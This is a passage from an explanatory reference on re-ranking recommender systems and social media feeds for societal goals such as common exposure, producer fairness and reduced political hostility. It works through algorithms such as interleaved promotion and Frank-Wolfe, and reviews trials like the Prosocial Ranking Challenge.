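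For each of the five positions, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses the promoted list if the number is above p. The table uses the same random numbers for a high and a low p. NDCG is calculated with X1, X2 and W1 as the user's assumed hidden likes. Familiarity is the average exposure of the category's films, with γ set to 0.8. Films outside the five shown get no exposure.

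| Position | Random number | Personal list | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | X1 | X1 | A1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | X2 | A1 | W1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | W1 | X2 | X1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | X3 | W1 | AW |
| 5 | 0.40 | A1 | X3 | W2 |
| NDCG | | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Familiarity with West African films | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Familiarity with films by women | | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

When p is 0.8, familiarity with West African films doubles and NDCG falls modestly. Familiarity with films by women falls, because promoting A1 moves W1 down one place. When p is 0.2, familiarity with both categories rises greatly, but X2 no longer appears in the user's list.

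The random draws don't suit commonality, which falls sharply when some users are shown no promoted films. With p at 0.8, about a third of users would get none in the first five positions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Reserving the same position for a promoted film in everyone's list would avoid this.

### Results on the film data

Ferraro and colleagues applied interleaved promotion to the recommenders in their film comparison. As they promoted more films, commonality rose and NDCG fell smoothly. Most recommenders kept their original NDCG order when compared at the same commonality.

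Some recommenders with low initial NDCG changed places in the NDCG ranking. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that these systems had been ranking films from the chosen categories too low, and that promotion partly corrected this. If a weak recommender puts a West African film that the user likes in 200th place, moving it into the top ten raises NDCG and offsets some of the loss from displacing other films. The changes could also have a simpler cause. With more promotion, NDCG depends more on how well a recommender orders films within each category, which a system that is weak overall may do well.

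As with random ranking's high score, some of the rise in commonality may come from positions that almost nobody reads. The study's promoted list cycles through around 16 film categories. If few films belonged to more than one category, the last category's first film would appear at about position 32 when p is 0.5, and only about one user in a thousand would reach it when γ is 0.8. Editors who want people to see the films would have to choose fewer categories or rotate which ones they promote.

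Ferraro and colleagues present the algorithm as a proof of concept and expect more sophisticated methods to lose less utility.

### A shared category without a shared film

Interleaved promotion promotes each user's own favourites within a category, so two users may have no film in common. Suppose a recommender scores the documentaries F1 and F2 at 0.6 and 0.5 for Ana, and at 0.4 and 0.7 for Ben. The algorithm promotes F1 to Ana and F2 to Ben, for a total score of 1.3. Promoting F2 to both would lower the total to 1.2 but give them a film to discuss.

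A service that wants its users to see the same films could promote one list to everyone, for example by ranking the films in each category by their average score across users. This would keep the algorithm simple but concentrate exposure on the few films at the top of each category.

Re-rankers can also coordinate users' lists directly. Da Silva and Jannach describe a calibration method that fills all users' lists together, one position at a time, and updates the system-wide mismatch after each addition. It was the second slowest method in a comparison they cite. It would also be awkward for a service that builds each list when the user opens the app.

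### Films that never reach the re-ranker

A re-ranker can promote only what the recommender retrieves. In the calibration studies that da Silva and Jannach surveyed, the candidates are always the recommender's top items, most often the top 100 but sometimes as few as ten or as many as 1,000. A small pool limits how irrelevant the final list can become, but it also gives the re-ranker fewer items to choose from.

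For a rare category, 100 candidates may not be enough. Suppose 38 of 3,900 films are West African. Even if each user's 100 candidates were chosen at random, about 37% of users would have no West African film among them. With 1,000 candidates, the share would be about one in 80,000. The problem is worse if the recommender favours popular films and few films in the category are popular.

To avoid this, a service could retrieve each user's best films from the chosen categories separately and add them to the pool.

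### Exposure without attention

Commonality would count a promoted film in second place as seen by most users, even if they all scrolled past it. It also doesn't account for whether unfamiliar films near the top make some users stop sooner, which would reduce the exposure of everything below, including other promoted films. Users also consume a lot outside recommendation lists, as Park found in a news app.

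Some evidence suggests that re-ranking can change what people choose. Da Silva and Jannach describe an online study by Alves and co-authors in which 500 people used a film recommender calibrated to show more low-budget and less popular films. With suitable tuning, the lists shifted participants' choices without lowering their ratings of the recommendations. Participants reported noticing the increased fairness only when the system told them about it.

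## Optimising utility and societal goals together

Re-rankers such as maximal marginal relevance combine two goals in a weighted sum. A service can also maximise ranking utility subject to a minimum level of the societal goal, or search for the whole Pareto frontier and let someone choose a point on it. These approaches can lead to different systems even when everyone agrees on the scores.

### Weighted sums, minimums and frontier searches

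*Scalarisation* combines several objectives into one score, usually a weighted sum. The table shows the earlier hypothetical systems A, B and D and a new one, G. Its last three columns give the weighted sum for three weights on NDCG, with the remaining weight on common exposure.

| System | NDCG | Common exposure | NDCG weight 0.4 | NDCG weight 0.6 | NDCG weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.34 | **0.46** |
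| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | **0.39** | 0.44 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.44** | 0.36 | 0.24 |

No other system dominates G, so it is on the frontier, but no weight gives it the highest weighted sum because it lies below the straight line between B and D on a chart of the two scores. D has the highest weighted sum when the weight on NDCG is below about 0.55, B from there to 0.8, and A above 0.8.

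Setting a minimum for common exposure can select G. If the minimum is 0.35, only G and D qualify, and G has the higher NDCG. However, a small increase in the minimum can greatly reduce NDCG. A minimum of 0.30 allows B, which has an NDCG of 0.45, but a minimum of 0.31 forces the service to use G, whose NDCG is a third lower. *LLMs as Orchestrators* (2026) nevertheless favours strict requirements for fairness, coverage of sellers and exposure of new items, because a weighted penalty lets a system miss a business requirement if it gains enough on other objectives.

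Searching for the whole frontier would reveal the sudden drop between B and G before anyone set the minimum. But real frontiers often have far more points than a person can compare, as *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) points out. It treats each objective as a voter and each point as a candidate, then uses voting theory to choose a shortlist from which someone still has to make the final choice.

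Scalarisation can use functions other than a weighted sum. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) allows any function that never falls when an objective improves and that is *concave*, meaning a mixture of two outcomes is worth at least the average of their values. One such function is the smaller of common exposure and 1.3 × NDCG. It gives G 0.39, B 0.30, D 0.26 and A 0.10, so it selects G.

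G may not be worth selecting, however, if the service can vary its lists. Suppose it uses B on half of all visits and D on the other half. If both scores average across visits, the result is an NDCG of 0.325 and common exposure of 0.45, which beats G on both. Mixing fills in the dents in the frontier, so every point on it now maximises a weighted sum for some choice of weights. But a weighted sum is still a poor way to choose a particular mixture of B and D, because all the mixtures tie at one exact weight, and the slightest change to that weight makes either B or D the sole winner. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two scores selects a single mixture here, with B on 60% of visits and D on 40%.

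### Priority for whoever has least

Do and colleagues use concave functions in this way to share utility among users and exposure among producers. They judge the result by its *generalised Lorenz curve*, which adds up people's utility starting with the worst-off. One outcome is better than another if its running total is never lower and is higher at some point.

| Utility of three users | Worst-off user | Worst-off two | All three |
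|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 7 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The second outcome is better than the first because it gives more to the worst-off from the same total. It is also better than the third, which is perfectly equal but leaves every user worse off. A system that minimised the Gini index would choose the third.

To find outcomes that no other outcome beats, Do and colleagues maximise

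W = (1−λ) Σ ψ(uᵢ) + λ Σ ψ(vⱼ),

where uᵢ is user i's utility, vⱼ is item j's total exposure and λ is the weight on items. The function ψ gives *diminishing returns*, so each extra unit is worth less to someone who already has a lot. With a logarithm, going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. Other choices of ψ give more or less priority to the worst-off, and Do and colleagues prove that every setting in their family leads to an outcome that no other beats. The proof doesn't say which setting to use.

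Giving strong priority to the worst-off can greatly reduce total utility. Do and colleagues used data from 13,000 Twitter users to simulate recommending people to each other, where a good match benefits both sides. The strongest priority they report raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but cut total utility from about 17,000 to 6,400. In a music test with 1,900 Last.fm users, their method gave users more total utility than the other methods wherever the Gini index of artists' exposure was 0.5 or lower. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation of exposure instead, a method that directly penalised that standard deviation did best. Both tests treated estimated preferences as the truth, so they compare ways of dividing predicted utility.

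### Ranking by adjusted scores

Maximising W looks impractical at first because an item's exposure depends on every user's list. The method also needs *randomised rankings*, which give each item a probability of appearing at each position for each user. With 1,900 users and 2,500 artists, that makes about 12 billion probabilities.

Do and colleagues avoid handling them directly by using the *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, a method from 1956 for maximising concave functions. It starts from the ordinary personalised lists and repeats four steps:

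1. It works out how much W would rise if each user had slightly more utility and each item slightly more exposure.
2. It gives each item an adjusted score for each user. With logarithms, the score is (1−λ) × relevance/uᵢ + λ/vⱼ.
3. It sorts each user's items by adjusted score.
4. It blends the new lists into the existing mixture, giving them a share of 2/(t+2) at step t.

Sorting is enough in the third step because, for a very small change, W rises by the sum of each item's adjusted score times the exposure at its position. That sum is largest when the items with the highest adjusted scores get the most visible positions.

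In the adjusted scores, a song with 2 units of exposure gets a boost a hundred times as large as a song with 200 does. Dividing relevance by uᵢ makes relevance count for more in the lists of badly served users, so boosted songs are less likely to displace those users' favourites. The gap between the result and the best possible W shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

This version still computes all users' lists together, but Usunier and colleagues adapted it to handle one visit at a time. The system keeps running averages of each user's utility and each item's exposure. When a user arrives, it uses these averages to adjust the scores, then shows the items sorted by adjusted score. The mixture builds up over successive visits. Storage grows with the number of users plus the number of items, and most of the computing time goes to sorting, which the service would have to do anyway.

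In simulations with 15,000 Last.fm users and 15,000 artists, the one-visit-at-a-time version improved faster than the original for roughly the first 1,000 visits per user, but the original eventually caught up. Few people visit a service more than 1,000 times while their tastes stay the same, so the early lead matters more than the later catch-up. But when fairness was weighted heavily, users' utility started low and recovered only gradually. The simulations assumed that the system already knew what each user liked and that each user's share of visits stayed constant.

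### Applying the method to commonality

The same approach could serve the commonality metric. The derivation that follows is this reference's own, and no experiment has yet tested it.

Start with one item of the category at rank r in a list of n items. The user has seen it if they stop at r or later. The chance of getting as far as r is γ^(r−1), and the chance of reading past the end of the list is γⁿ, so the chance of stopping somewhere from r to n is γ^(r−1) − γⁿ. Averaging over the category's items gives

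F = (1/c) × Σ (γ^(rank−1) − γⁿ), summed over the category's c items.

In the earlier four-item example, with γ at 0.5 and the category's two items at ranks 1 and 2, this gives (0.9375 + 0.4375)/2 = 0.6875, as before.

Ferraro and colleagues define commonality as the product of all users' familiarity, so its logarithm is a sum:

log C = log F₁ + log F₂ + … + log F_m.

If a user's ranking is randomised, familiarity is the average over the possible lists, weighted by their probabilities. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log C is concave and the Frank-Wolfe method applies. A service could maximise

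Σ (Uᵤ + β log Fᵤ), summed over users u,

where Uᵤ is the sum of each item's relevance times its exposure and β is the weight on commonality. At each step, every item in the category gets an adjusted score of

relevance + β/Eᵤ,

where Eᵤ is c × Fᵤ, which on a long list is the category's total exposure to that user. Items outside the category keep their ordinary scores.

For example, suppose γ is 0.5, β is 0.2 and the category has one film, a documentary called W. Ben's favourite film is W, so it is already at the top of Ben's list with an exposure of 1. Its boost is 0.2, which changes nothing. Ana rates film X at 0.9, film Y at 0.7 and W at 0.2, and has no interest in the rest of a long catalogue. W starts third on Ana's list, with an exposure of 0.25 and a boost of 0.8, four times as large as Ben's. The first three steps for Ana are:

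| Step | Exposure of W before | Boost | Adjusted score of W | New list | Share of the new list | Exposure of W after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | W, X, Y | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.47 | X, Y, W | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | X, Y, W | 2/5 | 0.40 |

The method overshoots at first and then corrects itself. An exposure of 0.40 is best for Ana, because the boost is then 0.5 and W ties with Y. After three steps, the mixture reaches this exposure by putting W first on 20% of visits and third on the rest. Putting W second on 60% of visits and third on 40% gives the same exposure and slightly more utility. Further steps move towards that solution, where Ana's utility is 1.225, about 6% below its original 1.30.

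Interleaved promotion, by contrast, uses the same probability of promotion for everyone, including people like Ben who need none. Targeting the boost at users who see the least of the category should achieve the same commonality with less loss of utility, though only a test on real data could show how much less.

The category's size doesn't affect the boost, because dividing F by c only subtracts a constant from the logarithm of F. Editors who want to promote several categories can add a separately weighted logarithmic term for each, so a film in two categories gets both boosts. Adding logarithms also keeps one category from dominating the others, as it can when researchers average the commonality scores. For the version that handles one visit at a time, a service would need to store only one running average per user and category.

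A short list may contain no films from the category, which makes the user's familiarity 0 and the boost infinite. Do and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant, η, before taking the logarithm. With η at 1, the value Usunier and colleagues used in their main tests, a user who never sees the category would get at most twice the boost of one who sees all of it. With η at 0.01, the boost could be up to 101 times as large. A large category needs an even smaller constant, because nobody's familiarity with it can rise far above 0.

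### Why seeing the same items needs a different objective

Each term in the formula for log C depends on only one user's list, so a service could optimise each user's list separately. Commonality differs in this way from fairness to producers, where an item's boost depends on how much exposure it has had across all users.

It also conflicts with one conclusion Ferraro and colleagues draw from their experiments, that cultural citizenship calls for "alternative, non-personalized interventions". Their metric doesn't require such interventions, because the lists that maximise it for a given level of utility are fully personalised, with each user getting their own favourites from the category.

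An objective that rewards showing users the same items links their recommendations, but it isn't concave. Suppose two users get one film each, either F1 or F2. They have one film in common if both get F1 or both get F2. If the service mixes these outcomes by tossing a separate coin for each user, they have a film in common only half the time. The mixture is worse than either outcome, so the guarantee behind the Frank-Wolfe method no longer holds.

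An algorithm that improves one list at a time can get stuck for the same reason. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben would both be better off watching the same comedy than their separate favourites, but changing only one person's film never raises their total benefit, so the algorithm would leave them with their favourites. A practical alternative is to choose the shared items first and then personalise the remaining positions, as newspapers do when editors fix the top stories.

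*Balanced exposure to user groups*, which Usunier and colleagues propose for job adverts, is a partial substitute for common exposure. It links users by penalising differences in how much each item reaches different groups, and the penalty keeps the objective concave. In their Last.fm simulation, they could make artists' exposure almost identical for male listeners, female listeners and those listed as "other", with very little loss of utility for users. A broadcaster could balance exposure across regions or age bands, so that a documentary doesn't reach only one of them.

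Equal exposure across groups is still weaker than common exposure. An item that nobody sees has equal exposure across groups, and so do F1 and F2 when a coin toss decides which film each user sees. Treating each user as a separate group would bring the goal closer to identical lists, but the system would then have to store a number for every pair of user and item, which is impractical on a large service. Convergence is also slower with small groups.

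### Searching for a frontier for each user

Do, Usunier and their co-authors ran only simulations. Three methods from 2026 also have only offline results, and none has common exposure as an objective. Two of them search for a separate Pareto frontier for each user.

*HiMARS* (Lotfian and Kabgani, 2026) searches for ten-item lists that are both accurate and varied. It first selects 100 candidates using item-based nearest neighbours. An *evolutionary algorithm* then starts with random lists, swaps parts between them, replaces some items, and keeps the lists that no other list dominates. After 200 rounds, it picks the list nearest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy and the best variety found on the frontier.

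They tested four versions on ten MovieLens users and ten customers of the clothing shop ModCloth. HANv2, the version with the best frontiers, also occasionally accepts a worse list in order to escape dead ends. Averaging the published figures for the ten film users gives:

| | Nearest neighbours alone | HANv2, average list | HANv2, each user's most accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
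| Average similarity between items (lower is more varied) | 0.35 | 0.26 | – |

The average HANv2 list was about a quarter less repetitive, but precision fell by 30%. The search often found lists more accurate than the original (last column), but a service couldn't reliably pick them out because it wouldn't have the hidden ratings that identify them. The clothing results add little, since every method, including nearest neighbours, scored zero precision for six of the ten customers.

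Part of the conflict comes from how HiMARS defines its objectives. Its search uses the same similarity measure for both, scoring a list as accurate if its items resemble those the user has rated, and as varied if they don't resemble each other. For a user with narrow tastes, items close to their history will nearly always be close to each other. A user might enjoy an item unlike anything in their history, but the search would score it as inaccurate.

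### Sharing what the search learns

Searching from scratch for every user is slow, so PreferRec, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, shares information between searches. It looks for lists that score well on predicted relevance, number of categories and novelty. Every few rounds, a small neural network learns which items appear in the good lists found so far across all users, then suggests new lists for each user. Removing this sharing made the results worse on all three datasets.

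Zhou and colleagues argue that earlier methods sacrifice too much accuracy for diversity and novelty. Their main example is EMMR, an evolutionary method whose NDCG on beauty products was 41.8% below that of ContraRec, a recommender designed only for accuracy. The table also includes GRU4Rec, the recommender they used as PreferRec's starting point. All figures are for lists of ten items.

| System | Beauty: NDCG | Beauty: categories out of 248 | Beauty: novelty | Films: NDCG | Films: genres out of 18 | Films: novelty |
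|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 0.270 | 22.2 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| ContraRec | 0.344 | 21.9 | 0.63 | 0.585 | 9.0 | 0.51 |
| EMMR | 0.200 | 23.5 | 0.74 | 0.346 | 8.7 | 0.72 |
| PreferRec | 0.371 | 21.6 | 0.71 | 0.550 | 9.6 | 0.71 |

The 41.8% gap probably overstates how much EMMR's multi-objective search reduces ranking quality. EMMR found the hidden item in its top ten as often as GRU4Rec on all three datasets, to four decimal places, which suggests that it started from GRU4Rec's candidates. Its NDCG on beauty products was 26% lower than GRU4Rec's. EMMR also gained much more novelty than variety, and its film lists covered slightly fewer genres than GRU4Rec's.

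PreferRec had better NDCG than GRU4Rec on both datasets and much higher novelty, but its lists weren't consistently more varied. On beauty products, they covered fewer categories than those of any other system in the table. PreferRec still had the best combined score for hit rate, variety and novelty, about 20% above EMMR's, because its gains in hit rate and novelty outweighed the loss of variety. A combined score is a form of scalarisation, so it can hide a loss on the goal that a particular editor cares about most.

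The size of the accuracy gain is hard to explain. PreferRec's hit rate on beauty products was 0.70, against 0.44 for GRU4Rec, even though its accuracy objective was GRU4Rec's own relevance score. The network may have learned something useful from other users. The test was also easier than real recommendation, because each system had to find one hidden item among 99 random ones. The gain might be much smaller for a service choosing from thousands of plausible items.

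Both methods optimise each user's list separately. PreferRec shares what it learns about good lists, but its objectives, like log C, do not depend on what other users receive.

### Weights that depend on the time slot

At Radio Télévision Suisse (RTS), Switzerland's French-language public broadcaster, curators choose one film for each television slot, and the right balance of goals varies from slot to slot. *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media* (Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a system that suggests a shortlist and leaves the final choice to the curator.

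The system gives each available film five scores between 0 and 1: likely audience, diversity, novelty, how well it competes with other channels, and how urgently RTS should use its broadcasting rights. It then takes a weighted sum. The weights depend on the time, day, season and channel, so audience might count for more on a Saturday evening than on a Wednesday night.

The system learns these weights as a *contextual bandit*, a method that observes the situation, makes a choice and learns only from the result of that choice. It uses *Thompson sampling*: it draws a set of weights at random from those that are plausible given the feedback so far, then ranks the films as if those weights were correct. When it has little data on similar slots, the draws vary widely, so it tries different balances between the five goals. The system updates the weights when a curator accepts or rejects a film.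 Curators can also mark which goals mattered most.

Maëtz and colleagues replayed two years of programming decisions and tested the system on 75 of them. They counted a shortlist of ten as a strict match if it included the film the curator had chosen, and as a relaxed match if at least one film met the curators' rules for that slot, such as family viewing on Saturdays.

| Method | Strict match | Relaxed match |
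|---|---|---|
| Learned weights that vary by slot | 18.7% | 98.7% |
| Standard contextual bandit (LinUCB) | 18.7% | 94.7% |
| Fixed weights agreed with curators | 20.0% | 92.0% |
| Likely audience only | 2.7% | 81.3% |
| Learned weights, the same for all slots | 1.3% | 80.0% |

There were few decisions, so the best system's lead over fixed weights on relaxed matches is only five slots, and the difference on strict matches is one slot. The relaxed test is also lenient, since a system could pass it even if nine of the ten films were unsuitable. The gap between fixed weights and audience alone on strict matches is much larger, and is better evidence that curators were balancing several goals.

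Learned and fixed weights, the two best-known options for a broadcaster here, also favoured different films. Learned weights gave top suggestions with more diversity and more urgent rights in three of the four types of slot, while fixed weights gave more novelty in all four. Maëtz and colleagues attribute the learned weights' results to past curators' efforts to use the whole catalogue well. Learned weights can therefore preserve old habits that nobody chose as policy, whereas curators can discuss and change fixed weights directly.

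RTS doesn't need an objective for common exposure here, because everyone who watches the slot sees the same film. Of the five goals, likely audience is the closest to common exposure, since a larger audience means more people share the experience. On a personalised streaming service, the same weighted sum could recommend a different film to every viewer, so a large total audience would no longer mean that any two viewers had watched the same film.

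## Re-ranking social media feeds for societal goals

Most tests of the methods described so far measured lists, clicks or viewing. Trials on social media have also asked people how they feel about their political opponents after a change to their feeds, so they provide better evidence of how re-ranking for a societal goal affects people. These trials have usually aimed to reduce hostility between political groups, and none described here set out to increase common exposure.

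### What Twitter's engagement ranking promoted

Social media platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will reply, repost or linger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this form of ranking utility, which is inferred from behaviour, with what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 American Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet.

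The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
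| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less. Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service, so a score based on behaviour would not have shown this dissatisfaction. Young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggested that such dissatisfaction arises because people with strong opinions interact more, so the algorithm learns to promote what they respond to.

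More recent audits suggest that the pattern has continued since Twitter became X. According to 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), a study of 715 American users found that the algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger, especially to Democrats. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its feed of followed accounts. The algorithm increased toxic content by 80% for left-leaning users but did not change it significantly for right-leaning users.

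### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The simulated feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty available, with ties broken at random.

This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

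Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It did not lower the list's total stated-preference score, because tied tweets have the same score. A more detailed rating scale would produce fewer ties, and so fewer chances to reduce hostility without lowering that score.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. Users' answers may also depend on whether they are asked about a whole feed or about individual posts. The young adults in the 2026 study named balance between left and right as one of the values they wanted in a news feed, but someone can want a balanced feed and still reject most individual posts from the other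 side.

### Bridging-based ranking

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, illustrate it with posts that members of two parties like to different degrees. For example, 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans might respond to four posts as follows:

| Post | Likes from Democrats | Likes from Republicans | Total | Lower of the two |
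|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Republicans | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Attack on Democrats | 4 | 84 | 88 | 4 |
| Flood relief appeal | 40 | 38 | 78 | 38 |
| Road repair plan | 30 | 45 | 75 | 30 |

Ranking by total likes puts the two attacks first, while ranking by the lower of the two figures puts the flood appeal first and the road plan second. Multiplying the two figures, as the commonality metric does with users' familiarity, gives the same order as ranking by the lower one.

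Platforms often don't know which side a user is on. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how Twitter dealt with this when choosing which user-written fact-checks to display, in the system now called Community Notes. The algorithm uses matrix factorisation to infer viewpoints from past ratings. It predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is the user's generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of the note's appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain, and the algorithm favours notes for which it is high.

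Suppose μ is 0.5 and users have viewpoints of +1 or −1. Everyone on one side rates note A helpful (1), and everyone on the other rates it unhelpful (0), so its viewpoint is 0.5 and its iₙ is 0. Note B averages 0.8 from each side, so its viewpoint is 0 and its iₙ is 0.3. If nine-tenths of A's ratings come from the side that finds it helpful, A has the higher average rating, 0.9 to 0.8, but the algorithm scores B higher.

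Bridging differs from common exposure in that it depends on who approves of a post rather than who sees it. A presidential debate that everyone watches and half the audience hates provides common exposure without bridging. Two users whose feeds contain only bridging posts may have no post in common, because they follow different accounts. Bridging can also work against commonality. A post about a minority's culture may get little approval from other people and rank low, even though the goal of cultural citizenship is for everyone to encounter such content.

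### Scoring posts with a language model

Counting approval requires reactions from many people, which a new post doesn't have. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam et al., 2023) instead uses a language model to rate each post for a societal value. A *societal objective function* adds this rating to the ranking, for example as a term in a weighted sum. Suppose a hostile post has a predicted engagement of 0.6 and a hostility score of 0.75, while a news report has 0.5 and 0. Subtracting 0.2 times the hostility score from predicted engagement gives the hostile post 0.45 and the report 0.50, so the report ranks first.

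Jia and co-authors re-ranked feeds using a model's ratings of democratic attitudes. They compared the model's ratings with people's and tested the resulting feeds in an online experiment. Rankings can use other values in the same way. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and co-authors that lets users re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

### A ten-day experiment on X

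Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this approach on real feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Affective polarisation* is hostility towards people who support the opposing party. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension in return for $20.

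Whenever a participant opened X, the extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan hostility, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of participants' feeds at the start. After three days with unchanged feeds, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for seven days, and a parallel experiment inserted extra hostile posts at random positions. Each experiment had its own control group.

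| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people, including controls) | More hostile posts (529 people, including controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval for warmth | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while reading (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
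| Rate of likes, control and treatment | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |

Both confidence intervals for warmth come close to zero, but two separate experiments had opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. The survey after the trial found no significant difference in emotions.

The effect on engagement is less clear. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change and suggested that any effect would be small. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked posts at a 16% lower rate and reposted at a 38% lower rate than their controls. Differences that large would matter to a platform, and the trial was too small to rule them out. According to The Decoder's report on the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked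 fewer posts.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Three came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two. The sample was 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group.

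The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
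| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, threats and outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
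| Add News | Added reliable news on topics the user already saw | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 |

Together, the rankers lowered affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, a small but significant effect. Part of the polarisation index was the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party, which was about 40 points on a 100-point scale. This gap narrowed by 1.5 points, but the change was not significant at the 5% level by itself. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

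They also report that time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day across all five rankers, and conclude that bridging content need not conflict with an engagement-based business. This figure probably describes only the first two rankers. On every platform, the estimated effect on time for all five rankers is within 0.001 minutes of the estimate for the first two combined, while the five separate estimates for X average 0.13 minutes. A likely cause is that the statistical model compares users who share a start date, and it assigned most of the control group the start date of the first two rankers. The other three started about a month later, so they had few matching controls.

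In the separate estimates, only Diverse Approval significantly changed total time across the three platforms combined, lowering it by 0.30 minutes from a daily average of about 8.5. On X, it lowered time by about 17%.

The first two rankers also show that a platform may lose little by giving up its own order. They ignored the platform's ranking within each batch of up to 50 posts and sorted by the language scores alone. Posts moved by about 30% of the batch's length on average, close to the 33% expected from a random shuffle, yet people did not spend less time on X. However, the platform still chose each batch, so the posts available to the rankers still depended on engagement.

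### What counts as a test of bridging

The two Uprank rankers score a post's tone rather than opponents' approval of it, despite their names. Only Diverse Approval selects for approval across party lines, and it had the smallest effect on polarisation.

This is weak evidence against bridging because the ranker used estimated approval instead of real approval. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and a post qualified if both scores were at least 3. The team did not systematically check these scores against people's reactions, so some posts may have interested neither side. Replacing posts does not by itself explain the drop in time spent on X, since Challenging Stereotypes also replaced posts and time on X rose.

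### Other trials, including null results

Stray and colleagues cite earlier experiments during the 2020 US election that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds or reduced content from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation.

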